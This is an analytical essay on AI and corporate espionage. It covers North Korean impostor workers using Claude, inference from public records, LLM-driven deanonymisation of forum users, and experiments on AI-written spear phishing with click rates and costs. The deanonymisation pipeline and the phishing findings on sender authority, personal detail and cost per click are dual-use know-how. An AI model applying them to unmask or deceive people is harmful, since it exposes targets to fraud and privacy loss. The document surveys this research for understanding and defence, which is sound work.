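Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its model, Claude, to invent professional backgrounds, prepare for interviews and do the programming once they were hired. The company concluded that some of them could neither write code nor communicate professionally in English without it. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many jobs it could fill. If AI can do the work, almost anyone with a stolen identity could hold such a job.

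This is the clearest documented case of AI changing how one of these schemes works, but Anthropic could read what the workers asked its model and could not watch them at their jobs. Someone who asks for help with an elementary task may be incompetent, or may be short of time because they hold four jobs at once. Kapko reports no use of AI by Kurrle's associates, who were good at getting job offers but struggled to keep the jobs.

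Better AI could help a false employee keep his access for longer, because employers have less reason to look closely at a worker whose code is always good. But it could also reduce the number of remote programming jobs he can apply for, if employers use AI for ordinary programming instead.

There is less evidence on altered faces and voices. In April 2025 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that a person with no experience of image manipulation could produce a false face for live video in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer. That summer Microsoft reported that North Korean workers were using AI to put their own photographs on stolen identity documents and were experimenting with voice-changing software, but it had not itself seen them use an artificial voice and face together in an interview. The worker who appeared as Kurrle that year apparently did not try to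 look Kurrle's age.

A false employee can sometimes get through video interviews without a live disguise. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews. He had used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered stock photograph that resembled him. The company's monitoring software detected him when he began loading malware onto his new laptop, and its security staff cut off the machine within about half an hour. A patient spy who just did the job would have been much harder to detect.

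### Counting approaches to contractors

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency identified roughly 2,900 incidents in fiscal 2025, up from just over 2,700 in its previous report. Reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000, according to IANS, so the share of reports that led to an incident rose from about one in twelve to one in eight.

The rise of about 200 incidents may have occurred because foreign collectors became more active, staff sent in fewer worthless reports, or the agency changed how it sorts them. The agency's officials do not use one standard. Its director, David Cattler, said that 3,000 to 4,000 of the 32,000 reports were serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). In Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, another official gives 4,000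 or 5,000 credible reports out of 30,000 a year. The rise is small compared with the differences between these counts.

Each incident is also an attempt, and the count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded. It also favours methods that leave something to forward to the security office, such as résumés and emails. An engineer who takes a paid call from a false consultancy at home, and suspects nothing, doesn't report it. Email was the channel for 32 percent of the approaches in a report that DCSA released in January 2026.

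This makes the figures a poor test of whether AI is helping foreign services. Reports should rise if AI lets them approach more people, but fall if it makes the approaches more convincing, because fewer people will find them odd. A drop of nearly a third could mean that contractors are safer or that they are noticing fewer approaches.

AI could make the reports more useful, however. Suppose a false supplier contacts one engineer at each of ten companies. Each company sees a single odd email, and only somebody who reads all ten reports together can recognise the campaign. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agency's computer system lacks the analytical tools to identify risks and regional trends easily, according to HSToday's *GAO*. A language model can easily compare 22,000 short texts.

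### Checks on applicants and companies

The same agency is using AI to speed up its background checks for security clearances. One official says in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that AI makes many tiny decisions and then passes the result to a person. Cheaper checks would let companies examine applicants and suppliers whom they now take on trust.

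A faster background check would not have stopped Kurrle's associates, though, because it would have found a real man with a clean record and a real top secret clearance. KnowBe4 ran a check too, and the stolen identity passed because it belonged to a real American. Such checks establish whether the person named in the application is suitable, but not whether the applicant is that person.

AI may be better at examining companies. It can compare a consultancy's claimed history with company registers, the age of its website, its address and its staff's supposed publications. Any current language model would also recognise false employees based on the cast of *Anchorman*. But operators can run the same checks on their own false companies and fix mistakes before anyone else sees them, so the false companies that survive will tend to be those the checks miss.

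Judging a real relationship is harder still. The Pentagon plans to use AI to look for Chinese ties among professors whose research it funds, after a watchdog criticised its shortage of staff for the task. Experts quoted in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) warn that AI misinterprets how research partnerships work, which may hide real espionage unless people make the final decision. Xu's scheme shows the difficulty, because Zheng's invitation involved a genuine university and thousands of honest academics accept similar invitations every year.

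AI helps least with tasks that involve other institutions or a physical place. Banks have to identify their customers, so a false company must either risk a bank's checks or pay in a way that looks strange, as the 13 consultancies did. An expert who insists on an ordinary transfer from the company's own business account makes the operators' work considerably harder.

North Korea's false employees need someone living in the country where they claim to live, because employers send laptops to an address there. Kapko names nine people whom federal judges had already sent to prison for helping the scheme. AI can't accept the deliveries, so the scheme still needs accomplices, each of whom can reveal it or get caught.

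References are easy to fake if the employer uses the contact details the applicant supplies, because an AI voice can answer those calls at any time, but it can't answer calls to a real university's switchboard. Xu could rely on people inside a genuine institution to confirm his story. Most criminals and private firms have no such help.

The strongest check is still to meet new staff in person. An altered face works only on a screen, so an employer can require new staff to collect their laptops in person and show their identity documents. For a remote worker this might cost a few hundred dollars in travel, compared with the almost $2,200 that one employer spent on training alone for the false Kurrle. An impostor could pay a double to collect the laptop, but the double would have to resemble the photograph on the documents and be willing to risk prison.

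## Reconstructions from public sources, by people and by AI

People who work from public sources, such as patents and job advertisements, use aggregation, which means combining harmless items into something sensitive. They need never contact the organisation, so nobody there can become suspicious and report them. The organisation also can't require them to turn up in person, as it can with a new programmer. They usually break no law.

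### How aggregation works

The analyst starts with the suspected activity and lists what it requires. A factory needs land, electricity, trained staff and official permission, and each of these leaves a record with somebody who may have no reason to keep it secret. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) quotes a 1958 *Wall Street Journal* article about American nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the timing of the tests secret, but the Civil Aeronautics Administration broadcast uncoded warnings telling pilots when to stay away.

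The next step is to collect the records and note what else could explain each one.

| What the project needs | Where it shows | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Job advertisements, professional profiles | Several people have resigned |
| Land | Property registers | Somebody else wants a warehouse |
| Electricity | Applications to the grid operator | A data centre is coming to the area |
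| Official permission | Planning and environmental permits | An existing site is expanding |
| Inventions | Patents, usually published 18 months after filing | The firm only wants to block its rivals |
| Machinery | Customs records, suppliers' accounts | Old machines have worn out |
| Buildings | Satellite and aerial images | The site belongs to another firm |

The analyst then looks for evidence that fits one explanation much better than the others. An advertisement for engineers could mean that the firm is opening a factory or replacing engineers who resigned. A single advertisement in a town where the firm has no premises helps more than another ten like the first, because resignations are unlikely to explain it.

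People who skip this step can reach badly wrong conclusions. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies treated Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes as evidence that it was preparing to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for artillery rockets, and investigators agreed with them after the invasion.

### A worked example: an unannounced factory

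This example uses invented figures. An analyst wants to know whether a battery maker is planning a factory near a certain town. The analyst thinks such firms build in about one suitable town in fifty, so the starting chance is 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. The analyst then finds four signs of such a plan.

| Sign | Chance of seeing it if the firm is building | Chance if it is not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
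| The firm advertises locally for process engineers | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| An unknown company buys a large industrial plot | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Somebody applies for a large power connection | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A permit application mentions solvent storage | 40% | 20% | 2 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, multiplies the starting odds by each ratio:

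1/49 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120/49

Odds of 120 to 49 are a probability of about 71 percent. With any one of the signs alone, it would have been below 10 percent.

The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent, and here they probably aren't. The buyer of the plot probably applied for the power connection too, and the buyer could be a warehouse company. If the application adds nothing to what the purchase already showed, the odds are 40 to 49, or a probability of 45 percent.

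The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. Suppose 80 percent of real factories would have needed a planning application by now, and 10 percent of towns without the factory would have a similar application anyway. Finding no application multiplies the original odds by 20/90, which lowers the probability from 71 percent to 35 percent.

Researchers usually score this kind of search by precision, the share of its answers that are right, and recall, the share of real cases it finds. If an analyst searched 1,000 towns, 20 of which were due to get a factory, and selected only towns with all four signs, the search would pick out about two towns. Its precision would be 71 percent, but its recall would be only 7 percent, because few real factories would show every sign.

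### What people have worked out

#### Share prices and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which metal the United States was using as fuel in its new hydrogen bomb. Colleagues who knew wouldn't tell him. He considered beryllium, lithium, thallium and thorium, used a government yearbook to find out which firms produced them, and got the firms' share prices from a broker. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's price had risen sharply, and he correctly concluded that the metal was lithium. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days RAND told him to withdraw it.

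Alchian later remembered the evidence as stronger than it was. He recalled the share price rising from about $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. In the newspaper records that Newhard collected, the price was $5.125 at the end of 1953 and $8.875 just before the first American test of a lithium-fuelled bomb, on 1 March 1954. It did not pass $13 until three weeks after the test. The shares finished 1954 up 461 percent, compared with 61 to 64 percent for three producers of the other metals, but most of that rise came too late for Alchian to use as evidence.

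*Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) tested what he could have seen by the end of 1953. The stock's rise became statistically significant in mid-November when measured against its behaviour from January to July. This result is fragile. The rise falls short of the usual threshold if the comparison period ends in June, and it is not significant until the end of March if data from later in 1954 are included.

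Another possible explanation is that investors had heard in advance about the company's revenue per share, which it reported on 30 November as eight times as high as a year earlier. But large government orders for lithium would also have raised revenue, so the increase may itself have come from those orders.

Alchian's shortlist made his task much easier. A random guess among the four metals would have been right a quarter of the time, and *Popular Science* had already speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into the bomb. People also retell the story because he was right, and an economist who drew the wrong conclusion from share prices would have had no reason to tell it.

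#### The Nth Country Experiment

Between 1964 and 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, employed three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to test whether they could design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it to the laboratory's experts, who told them what the result would be. The design took about three person-years of work, and weapon designers judged it credible.

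The experts' answers gave the physicists a big advantage that a real outsider would not have had. The physicists also only had to produce a design on paper. The Soviet Union had stolen a proven design and still needed years to make the plutonium.

#### Missile silos in the desert

In June 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California announced that they had found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. One of them, Decker Eveleth, had searched commercial satellite images of the desert for inflatable shelters like those China had put over silos at a known training site. A few weeks later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists described a second field near Hami, and other analysts soon found a third.

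Some Chinese commentators said that the Yumen site was a wind farm, which would also have foundations at regular intervals. The shelters were better evidence than the spacing because they matched those at a known missile site. The US Defense Department later counted all three sites as silo fields. The images could not show how many of the silos would hold missiles, because a country can build 120 silos and move a few missiles between them.

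#### Data centres

AI companies can limit knowledge of a training method to a few people, but they can't hide the data centres where they use it. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. It can estimate a site's power use from the cooling equipment outside, because nearly all the electricity the computers use becomes heat.

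Comparing two sources can reveal more than either does alone. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, photographed Elon Musk's xAI data centre in Memphis from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. The mayor said only 15 were on. The group then took thermal images, which showed 33 turbines giving off heat.

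This gives a competitor a fair idea of how much computing power a company has and when it will get more, but not of what the company is training or how.

### What the law says about harmless pieces

Governments have long withheld information that looks harmless on the grounds that an adversary might combine it with other information. American lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory, and US agencies can use it to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about CIA research into controlling human behaviour, the Supreme Court allowed the CIA to withhold apparently innocuous facts that might help an observer identify an intelligence source.

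The law professor David Pozen objects in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) that officials can apply this argument to almost any document and that judges have few ways to test it. AI makes the danger more realistic because combining a million documents no longer takes a large staff. But a court could also use AI to test the argument, by having someone give a model the public record with and without the disputed item and checking whether the item brings the model closer to the secret.

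Companies might lose some legal protection, because information that outsiders could readily find out by proper means is not a trade secret. If anyone with a language model can work out a supplier list from customs records in an afternoon, a defendant could argue that the list was never a trade secret. A court might disagree, because a list that is easy to work out today may have been hard to work out when the defendant took it.

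Looking at something in plain view is usually a proper means of learning a trade secret, but there is a well-known exception. In 1969 the chemical company DuPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, for a secret method of making methanol. The plant had no roof yet, so parts of the process were visible from above. Two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, took 16 pictures from an aeroplane for a client they refused to name.

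In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court held that DuPont could sue two photographers under Texas law for taking aerial pictures of its unfinished plant, even though they had not trespassed or broken any promise of secrecy. The judges thought it unreasonable to make a company pay for a roof over the plant to defeat what they called "a school boy's trick".

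It is unclear how far that reasoning extends to satellites. The Christophers flew over DuPont's plant specifically to learn about it, whereas a satellite company photographs the whole district for thousands of customers, and a competitor who buys the picture hasn't sent anyone to spy on DuPont. But the competitor's purpose may be the same, and the judges cared whether the victim could reasonably have protected itself.

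### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Many people discuss their work online under invented names. A recruiter looking for an insider would want to know which engineer wrote bitter posts about management. Such posts often mention a city, a former job or an unusual hobby. An investigator could combine these details to identify the writer, but that might take hours for each person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can do this work.

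Their first test used 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of what remained to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person in 226 cases, named the wrong one in 25, and gave no name in the other 87. It therefore identified 67 percent of the members, and 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. At $1 to $4 per attempt, trying to identify 5,000 accounts on an industry forum would cost $5,000 to $20,000.

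Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying very hard to be anonymous, so careful people are probably harder to identify. The team also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent attempted 33 of these and offered 11 names. The researchers judged nine of them correct, but had no way to be certain.

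For larger tests the team divided the work into four stages:

1. Extract: a model reads each person's posts and summarises the personal details in them.
2. Search: software compares the summaries and produces a shortlist of similar candidates.
3. Reason: a model examines the shortlist closely and chooses the best match, or none.
4. Calibrate: a model rates how likely each match is, so that an attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

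In one of these tests, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The table shows the share of people they found when they set the threshold to give 90 or 99 percent precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method that matches listed attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search stage only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
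| With the reasoning stage | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning helps most when the attacker can tolerate few mistakes, as when a recruiter wants to avoid approaching an engineer about complaints that someone else made.

Another test shows how aggregation makes people easier to identify. The researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them using only the films and the opinions about them. At 90 percent precision, they correctly matched 3.1 percent of users whose two profiles had one film in common, and 48.1 percent of those with ten or more.

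#### When the person isn't there

In most of these tests, every person had a matching account somewhere in the pool. A recruiter can't assume that, because many engineers never post anything. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what this does to precision:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have an account in the pool. Of those people, the attack matches a share T to the right account and a share W to the wrong one. It also names an account for a share F of the people who have none in the pool.

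Suppose T is 50 percent, W is 5 percent and F is 1 percent. If everybody has an account, precision is 91 percent. If only one person in 100 has one, precision falls to 32 percent, so about two out of three matches are wrong.

An attacker can respond by accepting only the surest matches. The researchers calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 has a matching account, their method still finds about 9 percent of the people who can be found, at 90 percent precision. That would require F to be no more than about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate, so this result is much less certain than the others.

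The number of accounts alone has a smaller effect. When the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 68 to 55 percent. The researchers extrapolate to about 45 percent for a million accounts.

They doubt that AI companies can block such attacks, because each stage looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. The profiles could also help an attacker write more convincing deceptive messages.

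#### From people to projects

These results don't show how well AI can infer a company's unannounced projects. Whether a forum member has a LinkedIn profile is already settled, and any such profile is on the web. An unannounced factory has no such page, and the company may still decide not to build it.

For a fair test, researchers could collect the patents, job advertisements and permits that were public six months before each of fifty past announcements, and ask both a model and human analysts what the company was planning. They would have to include companies that announced nothing, to see how often the model predicts a project that doesn't exist. They would also need announcements more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise contain the answers.

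### Placing a photograph

A photo from an employee's business trip may reveal where a firm is looking for a site or a supplier. Haas and colleagues (2024), in *PIGEON*, trained a model to work out where street images were taken. More than 40 percent of its guesses were within 25 kilometres of the right place. It also won all six matches against a leading professional player of GeoGuessr, a game based on the same task.

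A location estimate that is off by 25 kilometres cannot identify a building, but it may be enough for an analyst to tell which of five possible towns the engineers visited. General-purpose models can now also estimate a photograph's location from road markings, plants and the style of the street lamps, so the analyst no longer needs a specially trained system. A photograph of a laboratory bench offers fewer such clues.

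### Guesses that a computer can check

#### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI model worked out where the NSA got the seeds for several elliptic curves, a question that had puzzled cryptographers for more than 25 years. Elliptic curves are equations that much of the internet uses for digital signatures, and a seed is a number that determines part of each curve. The NSA supplied the seeds for the curves in an American standard adopted in 2000 but didn't explain their origin. Some people suspected that it had tried many seeds until it found curves with a weakness only it knew about. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the agency had put such a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator.

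The best clue was the recollection of Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had produced the seeds. He said he had made them by scrambling a humorous English message. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his suggestion that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People tried and failed to find the phrase, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a reward for finding it.

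An Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the message. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Claude found the answer in less than 30 minutes. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), Claude guessed that the NSA's software had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator, and wrote a program to look for the patterns that such generators leave.

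Some of the seeds had a zero at the start of every 32-bit block. This pattern would occur by chance only about once in 5,810 times, and it fitted one common generator. This type of generator can be run backwards, so Claude could calculate the value from which each run had started. These values were clock times, and they showed that all ten seeds for the main family of curves came from runs between May 1997 and April 1998.

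Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that he checked the result with his own version of the generator and paid the reward. He calculates that even if the NSA had picked the starting times on purpose, it could have chosen among only about a billion possibilities. The hypothetical method people had feared for planting a weakness relied on about a trillion times as many. He still can't explain why about half of the usable seeds are missing from the standard.

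#### Why the problem suited AI

Testing a guess about the seeds took little computing time, and a correct guess was unmistakable. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If each second gives a starting value and each run produces 10,000 candidate seeds, there are about 600 billion candidates to check. But there are about 10^48 possible seeds of that length, so even one exact match by luck is practically impossible. Cook describes the search as a mix of cleverness in choosing what to try and brute force in trying it.

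It may also have helped that nobody told Claude about the message. Solinas had no apparent reason to mislead anyone, but his mistaken memory still misled people for years. This is only one success, though, and a company is more likely to publish its model's successes than its failures.

#### Rebuilding source code

A similar check works on software. When a company sells a program, the customer gets machine instructions but not the programmers' source code, which has meaningful names and comments. An AI system can propose source code for one part of the program, turn it into machine instructions and compare the result with the original instructions. If they differ, it tries again.

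404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026) reports that hobbyists now use AI in this way to rebuild commercial video games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. An exact match shows that the new code does the same thing as the old, but it doesn't recover the comments in which programmers explained why the code works that way.

Taking a product apart is usually lawful, so the technique threatens any company that relies on customers being unable to read its software. It doesn't help with a program that runs only on the company's own computers, because an outsider has nothing to compare a guess with.

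Other secrets also vary in how easily an outsider can check a guess. A chemist who guesses a rival's recipe can mix it and compare the result with the product from a shop, though each trial takes time and materials. Nobody can check a guess about a sealed bid until the bids are opened, when it is too late to use the answer. AI should therefore be most useful for working out secrets from things an outsider can buy or measure, and much less reliable for working out an organisation's intentions.

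### False leads and decoys

A language model can write a persuasive case for a factory that doesn't exist. If an analyst asks only for evidence of a factory, the model will find some in almost any town. The analyst can reduce this risk with little effort by also asking the model to argue that the site is a warehouse, and to list the records that ought to exist for a factory but don't. The answer may still be wrong, and a competitor that cuts prices or cancels a project because of an imaginary factory could lose more money than it spent on the search.

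The organisation under study can also plant false signs. If firms that aren't building anything advertise for process engineers as often as firms that are, the ratio for that sign is 1 instead of 4, and the probability in the factory example drops from 71 to 38 percent. With AI, writing such advertisements takes almost no effort, but they waste the time of real applicants and the staff who answer them.

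False permits and power connections are much harder to produce than false text, because they cost money and involve officials, and lying to those officials may be a crime. Analysts should therefore give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, especially as AI-written text spreads.

Hiding who is behind a project can be easier than hiding the project. In 1964 and 1965 Walt Disney's company bought about 27,000 acres in Florida through companies with unfamiliar names. Local people knew that somebody was buying land and suspected various large manufacturers. Emily Bavar, a reporter for the *Orlando Sentinel*, worked out in October 1965 that the buyer was Disney's company, partly because Walt Disney seemed to know a lot about Florida when she questioned him. By then the company had bought most of the land at ordinary prices.

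A company can also look for clues to its plans in public information before a rival does. It could give a model everything it has made public, ask what the company seems to be planning, and then reword or delay whatever gave the plan away. It can do little about records that a grid operator or a planning office has to publish.

An organisation that learns how its secrets were discovered can hide them better next time. In 1995 American officials used satellite images to confront India about its preparations for a nuclear test, and India held off. The Indians also learned from the confrontation what the satellites could see. Before the tests of May 1998, their engineers worked at night and returned the heavy equipment to its usual place by morning, and American intelligence agencies gave no warning.

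## Experiments on deceiving staff by email, telephone and chat

Someone who has built a profile of an employee from public sources can use it to write that employee a deceptive message. This method is easier to test than bribery or front companies, because researchers can send people such messages and count how many respond.

### Why deception works on competent people

Most requests employees receive are genuine, and someone who checked every one would get little else done. People therefore tend to judge quickly whether the sender has the right to ask and whether the request fits what is going on at work. A deceiver claims a role with some authority, mentions a plausible context, and often adds a deadline to leave the employee less time to check.

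*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on 9,129 employees of a large university, about a third of them in student jobs. Each received one simulated phishing email (a deceptive message that asks for a click or a login), sent from an internal address as if an attacker had taken over a colleague's account.

| Apparent sender and subject | Clicked the link | Entered data |
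|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor, about professional development | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| An events address, about glasses for a solar eclipse | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| An unknown colleague, with a job offer | 4.7% | 1.1% |

The emails differed in subject as well as sender, so the supervisor's authority may not explain the whole gap. Technical knowledge didn't seem to help. Of the 201 people who worked in IT and information security, 27 clicked and 10 entered data, about the same rates as in the whole university.

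The researchers sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the internal address 4.8 as a reason for trusting the email, and urgency only 3.4. Some had talked to their supervisor about professional development earlier that day. This was a coincidence, but an email sent to thousands of people will reach some of them when it happens to be relevant.

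### AI against human writers

In 2023 people still wrote better phishing emails than AI did. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an experiment with 112 participants, up to 79 percent of recipients clicked on emails that people had written using psychological techniques, compared with up to 44 percent for emails by the AI model GPT-4.

By December 2024, AI-written phishing emails seemed to have become as effective as those written by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 people into four groups. In the control group, which got an ordinary scam email, 12 percent clicked. The rate was 54 percent for both human experts' emails and fully automated ones, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person could correct. The AI system searched the web for each target,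 wrote a profile and used it to write the email. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases.

This doesn't quite show that AI matched a human spear phisher. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, an invitation to apply for research posts, while the AI wrote a different email for each person. The groups were also very small. The percentages correspond to 13 clicks from 24 people for the experts and 14 from 26 for the AI, so the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction.

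The participants were easy targets too. Heiding and colleagues recruited them around universities with a $5 gift card, asked for their field of work and told them to expect targeted marketing emails, so an invitation to do research in that field would hardly have surprised them. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates, so its evidence is older than its date suggests.

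Bethany and colleagues compared writers on a much larger scale. They gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same instructions. Recipients clicked on 12.2 percent of the AI's emails and 10.9 percent of the professional's. The AI did clearly better only with the email about the eclipse (10.3 against 6.7 percent). Each writer produced just one text per subject, so the difference may come from one good or bad email. The researchers also adjusted the professional's drafts to match the AI's in sender, subject and urgency, which removed some of the choices that might have set a skilled human apart.

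The best comparison of human and AI phishing gives both writers the same facts about each target. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) did this at the Technical University of Braunschweig, which has 7,741 employees. The AI system started from an email address, read the first five search results, then wrote a profile and an email. A senior researcher with phishing expertise did the same for 100 people, with five minutes for research and two for writing. The researcher's emails got clicks from 24 percent of recipients and the AI's from 10 percent. Two impersonal emails, one written by a person and one by AI, each got clicks from about 4 percent.

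So an expert with seven minutes per target did more than twice as well as the automated system. But Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that anyone can run on their own machines, to imitate an attacker with moderate resources, while Heiding's team used some of the strongest models of 2024. None of these trials used a model from 2026, so they probably all understate how well AI can now write such emails.

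The Braunschweig click rates are also lower because the university had warned staff a week beforehand to expect simulated phishing and told them to delete anything suspicious. Its staff representatives had insisted on the warning. Bethany's university, which runs such exercises every month, gave no notice of this one. The lack of warning made the test more realistic, but nobody had agreed to take part in an experiment.

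### How much personal detail helps

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personal emails almost triple the click rate, from about 4 to 10 percent. But they are also comparing different groups of staff, because the personal emails went only to people with some public information online, while most of the impersonal ones went to people with none. Some of the people without public information may rarely use their university email.

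The researchers also sent impersonal emails to 600 people who did have public profiles. Between 3.3 and 7.6 percent of them clicked, depending on the email and the size of the profile, with an average of about 6 percent. Compared with that average, personalisation nearly doubled the click rate. The subgroups had only about 100 people each, so this estimate is rough.

More information about a target didn't make the emails work better. Among the third of targets with the longest profiles, 6 percent clicked, compared with about 12 percent of the other people who got a personalised email. The AI reused slightly less of the profile in the email when the profile was long. Well-known academics may also have learned to recognise false invitations because they receive so many.

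Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, looked at why details help or hurt a deceptive email. They asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs, had GPT-4o write emails using more and more of those facts, and asked the workers what they would do with each email. "Open the link" made up 32 percent of answers when the email included only the name of the workplace, and 43 percent when it included the person's name, job title, duties, a coworker and a shared project.

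The participants knew that every message was simulated phishing, so these percentages don't predict real clicks. Their comments are more useful. Correct details about daily tasks made a message believable, but wrong ones made it unconvincing, as when a message mentioned lesson plans to someone who doesn't write any. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, often because the participant would have expected a call or a chat message instead. Comments about urgency were split almost evenly between positive and negative.

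Among people who wouldn't click, the share who said they would report the message fell from 37 percent for the least detailed emails to 28 percent for the most detailed ones. More people said they would simply delete it, which also helps an attacker because deleting an email doesn't warn anyone else.

Social media can supply such details. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used the public posts of 200 Instagram users to generate more than 18,000 emails. People who rated a selection found them less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry database. The study did not send any of the emails to the users, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

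They conclude that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts per person, because later posts add little new information. This measures the information in the posts, not how persuasive the emails are. The emails used very little of that information. A typical one named 17 to 50 people, places, organisations and other things, but only one or two came from the target's posts, and the AI had made up most of the rest. Invented details are a risk for the attacker, as Francia's participants showed.

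### What a click costs

Heiding and colleagues report the time, fees and click rate for each method, so the cost per click can be calculated. The table values time at $34.55 an hour, the American wage they use.

| Method | Human time per email | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 15 min | $8.65 | 11.5% | $75 |
| Human experts | 30 min | $17.29 | 54.2% | $31.89 |
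| AI with human help | 4 min 24 s | $2.58 | 56.0% | $4.61 |
| AI alone | 1 min | $0.63 | 53.8% | $1.16 |

On these figures, a click costs about 27 times as much with human experts as with AI alone. The researchers also use a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, at which a click costs about $5.06 with experts and 26 cents with AI alone.

But the table counts half an hour of the experts' time for every recipient, even though they sent the same email to everyone in their group. Writing it once and sending it to 24 people would have cost $17.52, or $1.35 for each of the 13 clicks. AI therefore saves a lot of money compared with people who study each target, but almost nothing when people can find one subject that suits a whole group. An attacker targeting a laboratory where everyone works in the same field may not need personalised emails.

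The AI system also took an estimated 260 hours to build, which the researchers value at $16,120. At American wages, it saves $16.66 per target compared with doing all the work by hand for each one, so it pays for itself after about 970 targets. That is too many for someone who wants one secret from one small team. This calculation has probably changed since 2024, because general-purpose AI agents can now search the web and send email without months of development.

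Czybik and colleagues estimate that each personal email costs about three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. Their human expert needed 700 minutes to get 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes per click. Half an hour of work is a trivial expense for a spy who wants a secret worth a million dollars, and the expert's higher click rate is worth far more to the spy than the money saved.

### From a click to a secret

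Clicking a link only opens a web page. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) points out that this is often not enough to compromise a computer, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. The attacker usually still has to persuade the person to type something in.

At the university in Bethany's study, 44 percent of those who clicked went on to enter data. The share was about 50 percent for the supervisor's email and 23 percent for the job offer, so a convincing sender also helps after the click. Heiding and colleagues didn't measure this share, so they estimated profits using the rate at which ordinary advertising turns clicks into sales, with a middle value of 2.35 percent. The gap between 2.35 and 44 percent shows how uncertain their profit estimates are, even though stealing a login isn't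 the same as making money from it.

A stolen login also doesn't guarantee access to confidential information. The company may require a second check, such as a code on the employee's phone, and the account gives access only to what its owner can see. None of these trials included an attempt to obtain a confidential document.

The two largest trials did not test mail filters, because both universities let the simulated emails through. At Bethany's university the automatic defences detected 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and missed 934, or about 5 percent. With the same miss rate, a filter at Braunschweig would have reduced clicks on the AI's emails from one for every ten sent to about one for every 200. Filters may do worse against individually written emails, though, since many work by recognising text or links from earlier scams. Heiding's emails did have to get past the participants'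 filters, and the team had to rewrite the ordinary scam email repeatedly before it got through.

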